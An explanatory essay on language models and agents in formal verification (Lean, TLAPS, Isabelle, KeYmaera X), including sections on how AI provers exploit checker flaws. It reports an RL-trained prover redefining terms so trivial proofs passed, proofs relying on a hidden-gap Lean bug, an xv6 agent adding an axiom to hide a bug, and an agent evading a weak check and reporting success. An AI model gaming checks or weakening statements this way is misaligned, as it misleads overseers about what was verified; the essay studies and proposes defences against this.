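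Six language models were tested on 26 proofs about protocols. The invariants were given and only had to be proved. Automatic provers alone completed 10 of the 26 proofs. With splits from a language model, they completed between 10 and 13, depending on the model. When the same models wrote whole proofs, they completed between 0 and 4. Splitting therefore worked much better than writing whole proofs, but even the best model added only three proofs to what the automatic provers had completed alone.

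Most of the whole proofs failed because they were not valid TLA+. Across the study's 119 problems, 93 of them mathematical theorems, at most 20.3 percent of any language model's whole proofs had correct syntax. For the splits, the figure was 63.9 to 86.8 percent. To split a claim, the language model only had to list assumptions and a goal for each smaller claim, and the program turned the list into TLA+.

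Some correct splits failed because TLAPS could not confirm them in time. In one case, a language model proposed the contrapositive of the claim as a smaller claim. The two are equivalent, but the automatic provers timed out on deriving one from the other, much as the arithmetic solver had difficulty with the skydiver's chain of inequalities. The split would not have helped anyway, because the contrapositive was as hard to prove as the original.

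### Keeping a search program in control

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that builds proofs in Isabelle about seL4, a small operating system that had taken people about 20 person-years to verify. At each open goal, a language model proposes 128 next steps, and Isabelle tries them all. The program repairs some rejected steps, for example by replacing a lemma that does not exist with a similarly named one. It discards goals that have a counterexample or that it has already reached by another route. For one theorem about adding machine numbers, the language model proposed 8,445 steps, and these filters left about a quarter.

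The program continues from the goals whose steps the language model rated most probable. If the search fails, it hands the 16 best goals to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls automatic provers.

This system proved 77.6 percent of the seL4 theorems, compared with 40.3 percent for Sledgehammer alone. Its language model had only seven billion parameters, and the team had trained it on other seL4 proofs. An earlier system, FVEL, used a similar model of the same size to write whole proofs and proved 7.8 percent. But the new system's success rate fell to about 20 percent for theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. In a sample of failed proofs, 61 percent of the errors came from steps that named a nonexistent lemma, method or constant.

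He and colleagues also estimated how much work the system would save a human expert. They gave it the first lines of each human proof and measured how many it needed before it could finish alone. By this measure, it saved 71.1 percent of the effort on average. The real saving is probably smaller, because the first lines came from a finished proof. A person starting from nothing does not know which first lines will work, and the very first line may contain the decisive idea.

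The search program in IC3Syn relies on the language model for much less. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) present IC3Syn in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*. It builds on IC3, a procedure that finds an invariant by excluding bad states. IC3 keeps a series of formulas. The first describes the starting states, and each later one covers at least the states the protocol can reach with one more action.

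IC3 looks for a state that the latest formula allows and from which a single action would violate the claim, then traces backwards from it through the earlier formulas. If the trace reaches a starting state, the protocol is unsafe. If it stops before that, IC3 needs a condition that excludes the state where it stopped. When two neighbouring formulas become identical, every action from a state that satisfies the formula leads to another such state, so the formula is an invariant.

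In IC3Syn, the language model supplies the conditions. One example is a protocol in which several computers vote on whether to carry out a transaction. A coordinator sends a commit signal if all vote yes, or an abort signal if any votes no or crashes. Any no vote or crash also switches on a flag. Part of the claim is that no computer aborts while the flag is off.

This claim is true but is not an invariant. If one computer has received the abort signal while the flag is off, the claim still holds because no computer has aborted yet, but it fails when the computer that received the signal takes its next action. The real protocol never reaches this state, and the invariant has to exclude it.

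Cao and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the complete invariant. It made 44 attempts in ten minutes, each with 13 to 26 conditions, and none worked. Many of the conditions were correct, but usually at least one was too strong. Several attempts included the condition that the abort signal goes out only if some computer has not voted yes, which is false if a computer votes yes and then crashes. The counterexamples did not show which condition was wrong, so the language model kept switching between similar versions.

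When IC3 controlled the search, the language model only had to exclude the state with the single abort signal. It proposed 15 conditions, and the program chose the one stating that the abort signal has gone either to no computer or to all of them. The search took 171 seconds and two requests to the language model. The model's typical mistake is still to propose conditions that are too strong, but the program tests each condition separately and discards those that fail.

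IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test, while Claude Opus 4.6 on its own found them for 23. The best earlier tool, IC3PO, uses no language model and solved 26. The hardest protocol, from the database MongoDB, took IC3Syn 75 minutes, and no other tool in the comparison solved it.

The search checks an invariant only for a small, fixed number of computers. Cao and colleagues therefore proved all 29 invariants again in TLAPS for any number of computers, with coding agents doing most of the work. The proof for the MongoDB protocol has more than 3,000 lines, none of them written by a person.

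### Whole systems built by agents

Proving most of the theorems about a system does not verify it, because a bug may be the reason a proof is missing. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified software in Lean, therefore counts a task as solved only if the agent has proved every specification.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the largest such project so far. In 102 days, Kaashoek, Zeldovich and a group of Claude Code agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 per line of code. They found 11 bugs in xv6 during the work.

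The main theorem describes what may appear on the console. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. This must hold for every order in which eight processor cores might act, and after any power failure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to make sure that this theorem and the hardware description were right. They tested the hardware description against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. The agents helped write thousands of lines of intermediate specifications, which needed less scrutiny because the main proof would fail if they did not fit together.

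The two researchers still planned the whole proof, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper's text. They found the agents good at proofs but "not at all good" at introducing abstractions. When verifying the file system, the agents described everything in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications too long to work with. The agents finished the proofs only after the researchers made them define files, directories and a directory tree.

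The agents were also weak at reasoning about concurrent parts of the system. People had to design the invariants for shared data and the ghost state, which, like a differential ghost, exists only for the proof. Once these were in place, the agents could usually complete the proofs.

Agents typically failed by adding lemmas and cases for days without getting closer to the goal. The researchers then stopped the agent, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. One agent got stuck on a function with a bug it had not found. It changed the code and added an axiom that hid the problem. Such an axiom can make a false theorem provable, so the team's build system lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

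Other agents sometimes helped where people had failed. One agent had spent about two days revising its design for part of the file system, and people had asked it several times to rethink the design, without effect. Two more agents then reviewed the design, and the three passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. After that, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

Smaller projects also show that someone other than the agent has to check its work. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote verified programs for checking the answers of automatic solvers. The agents' own tests passed, but independent reviews and further tests found serious errors, including a program that could print the wrong verdict. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a few defects in agent-written security software survived the proofs, and one agent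 got around a weak check and reported success.

### Can agents find the invariants?

Cao and colleagues write that finding inductive invariants remains beyond current proof agents, a claim they base on Yang, Neamtu and colleagues' December 2025 study of Rust programs, *VeruSAGE*. Cao and colleagues' own results show that this is too strong, since Claude Opus 4.6 found 23 of the 29 invariants without help from IC3. GPT-5 also found usable invariants for KeYmaera X, although people had often supplied most of the formula.

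The perfect scores on Iris don't settle the question, because people had already stated the lemmas. The xv6 project is better evidence, and it supports a narrower version of the remark. Its agents found invariants for the file system strong enough to show that the operating system would not crash. But these invariants did not connect the disk blocks to files and directories, so they were of little use for proving what a program such as `echo` prints. The researchers had to specify what kind of invariant they needed.

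The difference may be whether the invariants require new concepts. All the conditions for the voting protocol can be stated with votes, signals and flags, which are already in its description. IC3Syn's prompt even restricts the language model to such existing terms. For the file system, somebody first had to introduce concepts that the machine code does not contain. Agents seem able to find many invariants that use existing terms, but in late 2026 people still had to provide important ones that require new concepts.

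### Comparison with the tactic design

IC3Syn comes closest to the way people use KeYmaera X. Automatic search does the routine work, and when it gets stuck, a language model suggests a formula, which the tool checks like any other hint. The search by He and colleagues uses tactics, as KeYmaera X does, but the language model proposes every step, even routine ones, and the automatic provers help only at the end.

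To see whether dividing the work helps, it is best to compare results for the same language model on the same problems:

| Problems | Language model | Without a language model | Language model alone | Work divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 protocol proofs, Zhou and Tripakis | GPT-5 | 38.5% | 3.8% | 42.3% |
| 26 protocol proofs, Zhou and Tripakis | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.5% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 200 seL4 theorems, He and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.3% (all theorems) | 5.5% | 52.0% |
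| 29 protocol invariants, Cao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 79.3% | 100% |

Dividing the work helped in every case, and it can make up for a weaker language model. With Gemini 3 Flash, IC3Syn solved 27 of the 29 protocols, four more than the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 solved alone. Dividing the work helped least with the newest language model in the table, but the problems differ too much to tell whether the newer model is the reason. The coding agent that proved all of Iris needed no search program, only the prover's error messages and a few checks.

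Nobody seems to have compared IC3Syn with the best agents of late 2026 on the same protocols. Cao and colleagues tried an agent that called the verification tools itself, but it was slow and tended to stop too early. For now, the tactic-like division has the best record when the invariant is missing. Once the invariant is known, an agent can often write the rest of the proof on its own, as one did for the MongoDB protocol.

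## Flaws in proof checkers when an AI searches for proofs

All of these systems rely on a prover to tell proofs from failed attempts, but people keep finding bugs in provers. A human expert who runs into a bug that makes a false theorem provable usually reports it, because they want to know whether the theorem is true. An AI may have no such reason to report it. Many language models that write proofs are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward is for accepted proofs, the model is rewarded as much for a wrong proof that the prover accepts as for a correct one.

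### How a rare flaw becomes a likely one

Suppose that each attempt at a proof has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a flaw in the checker. Somebody who writes a thousand proofs will almost certainly never see the flaw, since the chance is about 0.1 percent. A system that makes a million independent attempts will probably hit it at least once:

```
1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000  ≈  63%
```

A second checker greatly reduces the risk if its flaws are as rare as those of the first and unrelated to them. An attempt then fools both only one time in a trillion, and the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds is about one in a million. But checkers often share code or ideas, so their flaws can overlap. If a tenth of the attempts that fool one checker also fool the other, the chance over a million attempts rises to about 10 percent. If the two have exactly the same flaws, it is 63 percent,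 the same as with one checker.

A language model that can read the checker's source code or its public bug reports can deliberately target a flaw, so the odds of hitting one by chance understate the risk. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't plan to exploit a flaw. Once a wrong proof has earned a reward, training makes similar proofs more common, so most accepted proofs may soon rely on a flaw that was hard to find.

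### Changing what surrounds the theorem

A language model learned to cheat the checks on its proofs while the Chinese company Meituan was training it to write proofs in Lean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of accepted proofs shot up around step 80. Meituan's software checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem was still the same. The model could edit everything else in the file, including the definitions and commands before the theorem. It needed some of this freedom to add helper lemmas, but the same freedom allowed it to cheat. For example, if a file may redefine "safe", the sentence "the train is safe" can stay the same word for word and become trivial.

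The team wrote a parser that compares the structure of the submitted file with the original statement and looks for such tricks. They made it part of the reward and resumed training from step 80. Then they tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own check | 1,003 | 715 |
| and the check of the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
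| and the new parser's check | 286 | 499 |

With the old reward, 713 of the 999 proofs that passed the old checks failed the new one. The repaired reward led to fewer accepted proofs but more valid ones. It reduced the cheating but didn't end it, since the model still wrote 203 proofs that only the parser caught. The parser catches only the tricks its developers thought of. The team noticed the problem because the pass rate jumped, but a trick that spread slowly would have looked like ordinary learning.

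### Proofs with hidden gaps

Lean users can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`. Lean then gives a warning, and evaluations usually reject any proof that triggers it. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one tactic report success without the warning, even though the theorem had not passed the kernel's ordinary check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found that at least three published proofs by the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

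The bug can distort a whole evaluation, not just three proofs. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 659 problems from a university mathematics competition. For every proof that compiled, they had Lean list the axioms it depends on. A gap appears in this list as a special axiom, even when the warning is missing.

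| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

When the model wrote whole proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of the five was a real gain. The audit also changed which language model came out ahead with tree search and 128 attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 36 problems, while DeepSeek's count fell from 44 before the audit to 25 after it.

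The tree search prioritizes directions in which many attempts compile, so it could pursue a false proof as readily as a real one. Vamshi and Yang do not claim that this explains the larger number of false proofs, and their figures come from a single run.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will "find and exploit any verification loophole" that increases their reward. De Moura, the creator of Lean, makes nearly the same prediction in the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. The word "any" is too strong for the evidence, since Vamshi and Yang audited two other provers in the same way and found no proofs with hidden gaps. A cautious developer should still plan as if the prediction were true, because nobody can tell in advance which model will find which flaw.

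### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A checker's kernel can also have flaws, as Lean's users learned in July 2026 in connection with the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

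On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps and Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain nested data types, so it could accept a meaningless definition. Lean's front end, which translates what users write into input for the kernel, does check this part, so a program could exploit the flaw only by sending the definition straight to the kernel, which Lean allows. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean team had a fix an hour later.

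According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager between two formal methods specialists, Kumar knowingly used the bug to draw attention to his company, and anyone who reviewed the proof could find the trick.

More worryingly, the disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs with an expression that the kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. A random attempt would hardly ever exploit two unrelated flaws in this way. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the disproof appeared so soon after the report of the nanoda bug, but he can't rule out that the language model had seen that report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suspects that language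 models have simply become good enough to find such bugs.

De Moura concludes that a second kernel still works, because fooling both took two different bugs, but that users need current versions. Later findings support this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. The Lean team fixed them all, and nanoda had none of them.

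### What the guards cover

Lean's developers offer a tool that combines several guards. Lean's *Comparator* is a judge for proofs from sources one does not trust. The person who wants the proof writes a file that states the theorem, and the AI submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what programs in them can do to the computer, and exports the results as data.
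2. It checks that the theorem and all the definitions it uses are the same in both.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel again and, if the user wants, through nanoda.

Comparing the definitions would stop a model from redefining "safe". A current version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof. The axiom check should catch hidden gaps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say Comparator does not address the DeepSeek bug, but this seems too pessimistic, since Vamshi and Yang found the gaps in their audit using the same kind of axiom list.

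Even when the statement is fixed, Comparator can't tell whether it is the one people meant. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) reports an experiment in which six kernel checks all accepted a deliberately misstated theorem. A statement with a blank for the AI to fill in is even easier to abuse. If people ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false", the AI can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial and correct, so somebody has to look at the answer.

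The list of axioms a Lean proof depends on exposes gaps and added assumptions. It also shows when a proof relies on Lean's whole compiler, which is much larger than the kernel and has had bugs that allowed proofs of contradictions. But a proof that exploits a kernel bug doesn't need an unusual axiom, so its list may look normal.

A Lean file can run programs while Lean compiles it, and a malicious one could tamper with the original theorem or with Lean itself. Rechecking the proof in a sandbox prevents this only if the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware work correctly, and if users haven't already compiled the AI's file. Somebody also has to do the rechecking, which can take a powerful machine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory on the author's computer but succeeded on one with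 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

**Several kernels.** Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026 and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those accepted the same one. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of closely related programs, so the number of checkers overstates their independence. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean, a well-known entry, as derived from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug.

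**Verified kernels.** The same checker, lean4lean, is part of an attempt to prove a Lean kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that it can check all of Lean's mathematical library and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel. The correctness proof is unfinished, and the missing part includes the data types behind the Collatz bug. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. A complete proof would show only that the checker follows Lean's rules, not that the hardware works or that the right theorem was chosen.

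Human review is the last check on a flawed proof that the software accepts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a 256-dollar bet between its authors, Max and Thomas, about whether reviewers would catch such a proof quickly. Max bets that within a year, somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and takes Lean experts at least 48 hours to refute. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs, bets against it. He too expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks that tricks leave conspicuous traces. For instance, anyone who wrote out the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as normal Lean code would get an error immediately. He does worry about exploits hidden in very large proofs.

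### How much belongs in the kernel

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the prover Isabelle, attributes the Collatz bug to Lean's design. He points out that Lean's kernel has complicated data types built in. Provers such as HOL Light and Isabelle construct them from a few simple axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. Constructing them this way takes a lot of work, and Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For users who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4 and, as the ultimate choice, Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

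Paulson also doubts that storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck is worthwhile. He compares it to towing a spare car that fails to start when the first one breaks down. When he wrote this, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every error OpenAI had found. That weakens Paulson's objection, although nanoda only confirmed errors that OpenAI had already found.

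Others suggested that Lean should restrict which programs can send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided because soundness must not depend on an untrusted part of the system refusing to produce bad input. An attacker can bypass that part, for example by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process.

De Moura's argument is convincing and compatible with Paulson's. The bug was in the kernel, so it is a reason to simplify or verify the kernel, but not to start trusting the software around it.

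### How KeYmaera X compares

KeYmaera X is close to what Paulson recommends because its kernel is small. GPT-5 also had fewer ways to cheat in KeYmaera X than the models above had in Lean. In the tests by Kabra and colleagues, GPT-5 could write only tactic scripts, so it could not redefine a symbol in the claim or send the kernel its own definition.

The weak point is the trust in outside arithmetic solvers, because the script determines which formulas they receive. Even if the kernel has no flaws, an AI searching for accepted proofs can get an invalid one accepted if it comes across a single false formula that a solver wrongly confirms. A long search makes this more likely because it can try many formulas.

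KeYmaera X also has fewer safeguards than Lean. Bohrer and colleagues' verified checker for exported proofs plays a role similar to nanoda's, but its original Isabelle and Coq versions could not do real arithmetic. Nobody seems to have published a search for bugs in KeYmaera X like OpenAI's search of Lean. KeYmaera X also has far fewer users, so a flaw could go unnoticed for longer.

The danger in the published experiments was probably small. Kabra and colleagues used GPT-5 without training it on KeYmaera X's verdicts, so a false proof accepted by chance could not have made later ones more likely. If GPT-5 tried a thousand scripts and each had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a flaw, the total risk would be about 0.1 percent. The danger would grow if someone used KeYmaera X's verdicts as a training reward, as Meituan did with Lean's.

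Before doing so, they could borrow some of Lean's safeguards. For example, a tool could collect the stored solver answers that each proof relies on, much as Comparator checks the axioms, and send each one to a second solver. This would work best for easy arithmetic. On the hardest formulas, only one solver might finish in time, leaving no second answer for comparison.

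## Proofs of the wrong statement

A flawless kernel can still certify a useless theorem, because it checks only whether the proof fits the formal statement. People have to check that the statement is right, and in KeYmaera X they sometimes have to change it during a proof. Mitsch and Platzer give three reasons why automatic search fails: a wrong system model, a missing invariant, and arithmetic that takes too long. When the system model is wrong, they expect the user to improve it. An engineer makes that change with a real train or escalator in mind, but an AI whose task is to close the open goal may make any change that closes it, whether or not the new model matches the real system.

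### Three repairs for an unsafe escalator

Suppose somebody forgets the test in the escalator program, so that the person may step down from any height:

```
x≥2 ∧ v≥0  →  [ (x:=x−1 ∪ x'=v)∗ ] x≥0
```

This claim is false. A person who starts at height 2 and takes three steps down is at 1, then 0, then −1. As with the faulty test ?x>0 in the first section, no invariant or tactic will help. A higher starting point won't help either, because the loop can repeat any number of times. Somebody has to change the statement in some other way, and the kernel accepts all three of these changes:

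```
A.  test before the step
    x≥2 ∧ v≥0        →  [ ((?x>1; x:=x−1) ∪ x'=v)∗ ] x≥0

B.  test after the step
    x≥2 ∧ v≥0        →  [ ((x:=x−1; ?x>0) ∪ x'=v)∗ ] x≥0

C.  contradictory starting conditions
    x≥2 ∧ v≥0 ∧ v<0  →  [ (x:=x−1 ∪ x'=v)∗ ] x≥0
```

Repair A restores the original program. A person can follow it by checking their height first and stepping down only if it is above 1.

In repair B, the person steps down first and the test comes afterwards. The prover turns the test into an assumption about the new height, so the goal for this branch becomes

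```
x>0, v≥0, x−1>0  ⊢  x−1>0
```

The formula to prove is already among the assumptions. The proof succeeds because the program discards every run in which the person has stepped too low, which no real controller can do. A person who starts at 2.5 and steps down twice is at 0.5. Another step down puts them at −0.5, and a test at that point comes too late to prevent the step.

Any dL claim that holds for A also holds for B, and vice versa. Both programs allow a step from x to x−1 exactly when x is above 1, and dL defines a hybrid program's meaning only by which end states it can reach from which starting states. The difference between them matters only when somebody builds a controller that carries out the statements in order. A safety proof normally covers every moment along the way, but a proof for repair B does not cover the moment between the step and the test, because no run can end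 there.

The same trick works on the physical part of a program. If the escalator runs downward, a helper can replace x'=v by x'=v & x≥0, which excludes every ride that carries the person off the bottom. The skydiver's differential equation also has the condition x≥0, but it is legitimate there because the ground stops the fall. The notation is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows about escalators and skydivers can tell which condition is justified.

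Repair C makes the claim empty, meaning that it is true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Quantifier elimination finds the contradiction without any reasoning about the program, so the same proof would work for any program in the box. The contradiction is obvious here because v≥0 and v<0 are next to each other, but it would be much harder to see among a dozen inequalities about drag coefficients and landing speeds.

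A claim in dL can also be true but empty because its program has no runs. The formula [?Q; α]φ is true for every φ if the test Q can never succeed. If a differential equation's condition is false at the start, the equation can't run even for zero time, so every claim about what happens afterward is true. A loop can always run zero times, which partly hides the problem. If nothing in the escalator's loop could ever run, the claim would still be true, but it would only describe a person who starts at height 2 or above and never moves.

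### Which changes need approval

Let S be the formal statement that people asked for. Proposing a new invariant, cut, ghost or tactic does not change S, so if the kernel accepts the proof, S is true even if the helper who made the proposal was careless.

A helper can replace S with a different statement T and prove T, but this proves S only if T implies S. In the escalator example, S is false, so no true statement implies it. Every repair that the kernel accepts must therefore give something up. Repair A gives up only the freedom to step down from low heights, which is acceptable, while Repair C unacceptably gives up all escalators. The kernel cannot check this difference, because it has no information about what people are willing to give up.

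People can therefore let an unreliable helper make changes that affect only the proof, but somebody who knows what the statement is for has to approve changes to the statement.

| What the helper changes | Example | What has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant, cut or ghost | x>0 as the loop invariant | the kernel |
| Tactics and their order | `QE` before `ODE` | the kernel |
| Arithmetic lemma | from A≥B, B≥C and C>D to A>D | the kernel, with its arithmetic solver |
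| Starting conditions | adding v<0 | a person |
| Test in the controller | ?x>1 before the step | a person |
| Differential equation or its condition | adding x≥0 to the ride | a person |
| The claim | x≥−1 instead of x≥0 | a person |

Nobody has to approve a change to the statement, however, if the prover can show that the new statement implies the old one. For example, a helper might prove the original escalator safe for every start with x>0. That covers every start with x≥2, so the new theorem is a step in the proof of the old one.

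The rule is easy to break by accident. KeYmaera X users can write invariants into the input file, which also contains the system model and the claim. An AI with permission to add an invariant to that file could also change a test in the model. Kabra and colleagues avoided this in their first experiment by letting GPT-5 write only tactic scripts. In their second experiment, GPT-5 guessed the control conditions, which are part of the statement. In a reduced version of this second experiment, the prover verified a solution other than the one people had requested.

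Differential game logic prevents a controller from winning by having all its runs discarded, because Angel loses when a test among Angel's own moves fails. But Demon loses when a test among Demon's moves fails, so a helper could still cheat by adding impossible tests there.

Some developers try to prevent bad changes to the statement by instructing the AI. The system prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids the AI to weaken a hypothesis or conclusion, choose definitions that make the goal vacuous, or prove a weaker corollary instead. If the faithful statement is too hard to prove, the AI has to leave the proof open, because "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". These instructions are right, but an AI can break them, knowingly or not. It is more reliable to compare the statement before and after with a program such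 as Lean's Comparator, although somebody still has to approve the first version.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Increasingly, an AI also writes that first version by translating ordinary language into a formal language. This translation, called autoformalisation, can change the meaning in many ways.

An AI modeling the same unsafe escalator in Lean might reasonably declare the height to be a natural number, which in Lean means 0, 1, 2 and so on, because the steps of an escalator are countable. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0, so 2−3 is 0. The person's heights are then 2, 1, 0, 0, and the claim x≥0 is true of every natural number anyway. A proof that the unsafe escalator is safe therefore compiles without an error.

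Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such flaws in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. They ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. The largest group was 1,518 possible divisions by zero, which Lean evaluates to 0. Another 796 were subtractions like the one on the escalator.

Most of these findings are only warnings, and one statement can trigger several of them. The checkers certified 398 findings by proving that the statement was either unprovable or trivial to prove. Half of the 398 came from ProverBench, a collection whose use of axioms let a prover "prove" a problem by citing it. Another 79 were statements with a concrete counterexample. The true error rate could be lower than 398 in 10,000, because the audit counted different versions of the same collection separately, or higher,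 because the checkers can't detect a sensible statement that differs from the original.

The audit includes several examples of that second kind. One original problem was to prove an inequality and find the cases in which both sides are equal, but the Lean version omitted the second part. Another translation expressed that N is the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number is a period. It did not exclude 0, and every sequence repeats after a shift of 0 places. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, so the theorem was empty in the same way as repair C.

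Errors that make a statement false are less dangerous than errors that make it too weak. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the blog Xena, gives an example of the first kind. His two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but allows all the numbers to be 0, so 0³+0³=0³ is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but nobody can prove it, so the error should come to light. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended one. If an AI translates a thousand claims and then proves as many as it can, the false ones will go unproved, and the mistranslations among the proved statements will be too weak, empty or about something else.

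Ammanamanchi and colleagues saw both effects. After they corrected 20 unprovable statements, one AI prover solved three of them and another solved two, where neither had solved any before. Success rates fell when other researchers repaired statements that had been too weak in a different collection.

A successful proof can sometimes be good evidence that the formal statement is correct. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This is plausible because a list with a wrong entry would probably miss a group, which would make the theorem false. Safety claims offer less of this protection because, although a wrong sign in a differential equation may well make a claim false, an extra assumption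 can never make a true claim false.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the one readers expect. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. But a reader who sees that a paper has Lean code could wrongly conclude that Lean has checked its main result.

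### A proved theorem and a certified argument

Even if the formal theorem matches the written one, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. The theorem is that x³−x²−x+1 is never negative for x≥−1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof based on this factorisation:

```
x³ − x² − x + 1  =  (x−1)·(x+1)²        wrong: at x=0 the left side is 1, the right side −1
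x³ − x² − x + 1  =  (x−1)²·(x+1)        right
```

They asked it to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. This proves the theorem, but the proof they supplied is still wrong. Somebody who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would conclude that the supplied proof was right.

This happens because the usual procedure accepts the first translation that compiles. If a step in the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation won't compile, so the AI has to replace the step to succeed.

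Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in one of the most prominent AI proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning the speed becomes infinite at some point. It published a written proof and a Lean proof. One lemma in the written proof estimates the size of a function and its first m derivatives, using m+4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m+5. The Lean version is therefore weaker, so it does not confirm the lemma as written.

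In this case the written lemma is probably correct. Its proof requires an infinite sum over a two-dimensional grid to be finite. Computing the m derivatives uses up m powers of the distance from the centre, and an earlier bound in the paper uses up one more. With m+4 derivatives, the terms shrink like the distance to the power −3, and in two dimensions any power below −2 is enough. The Lean proof uses the power −4, which is stronger than necessary and requires the extra derivative. Lean checked a different lemma, so a reader has to do this calculation to know that the written one holds.

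The second mismatch is larger. At one step, the written proof bounds the effect of pressure in terms of the size of a velocity difference. The Lean proof uses different inequalities and reaches a bound that also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the written bound from the Lean one.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly. It could fairly say that its repository describes the Lean code as formalising the paper's "results", which need not include every intermediate step. The press described the proof less carefully. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness", which is true of the theorem but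 not of the written argument.

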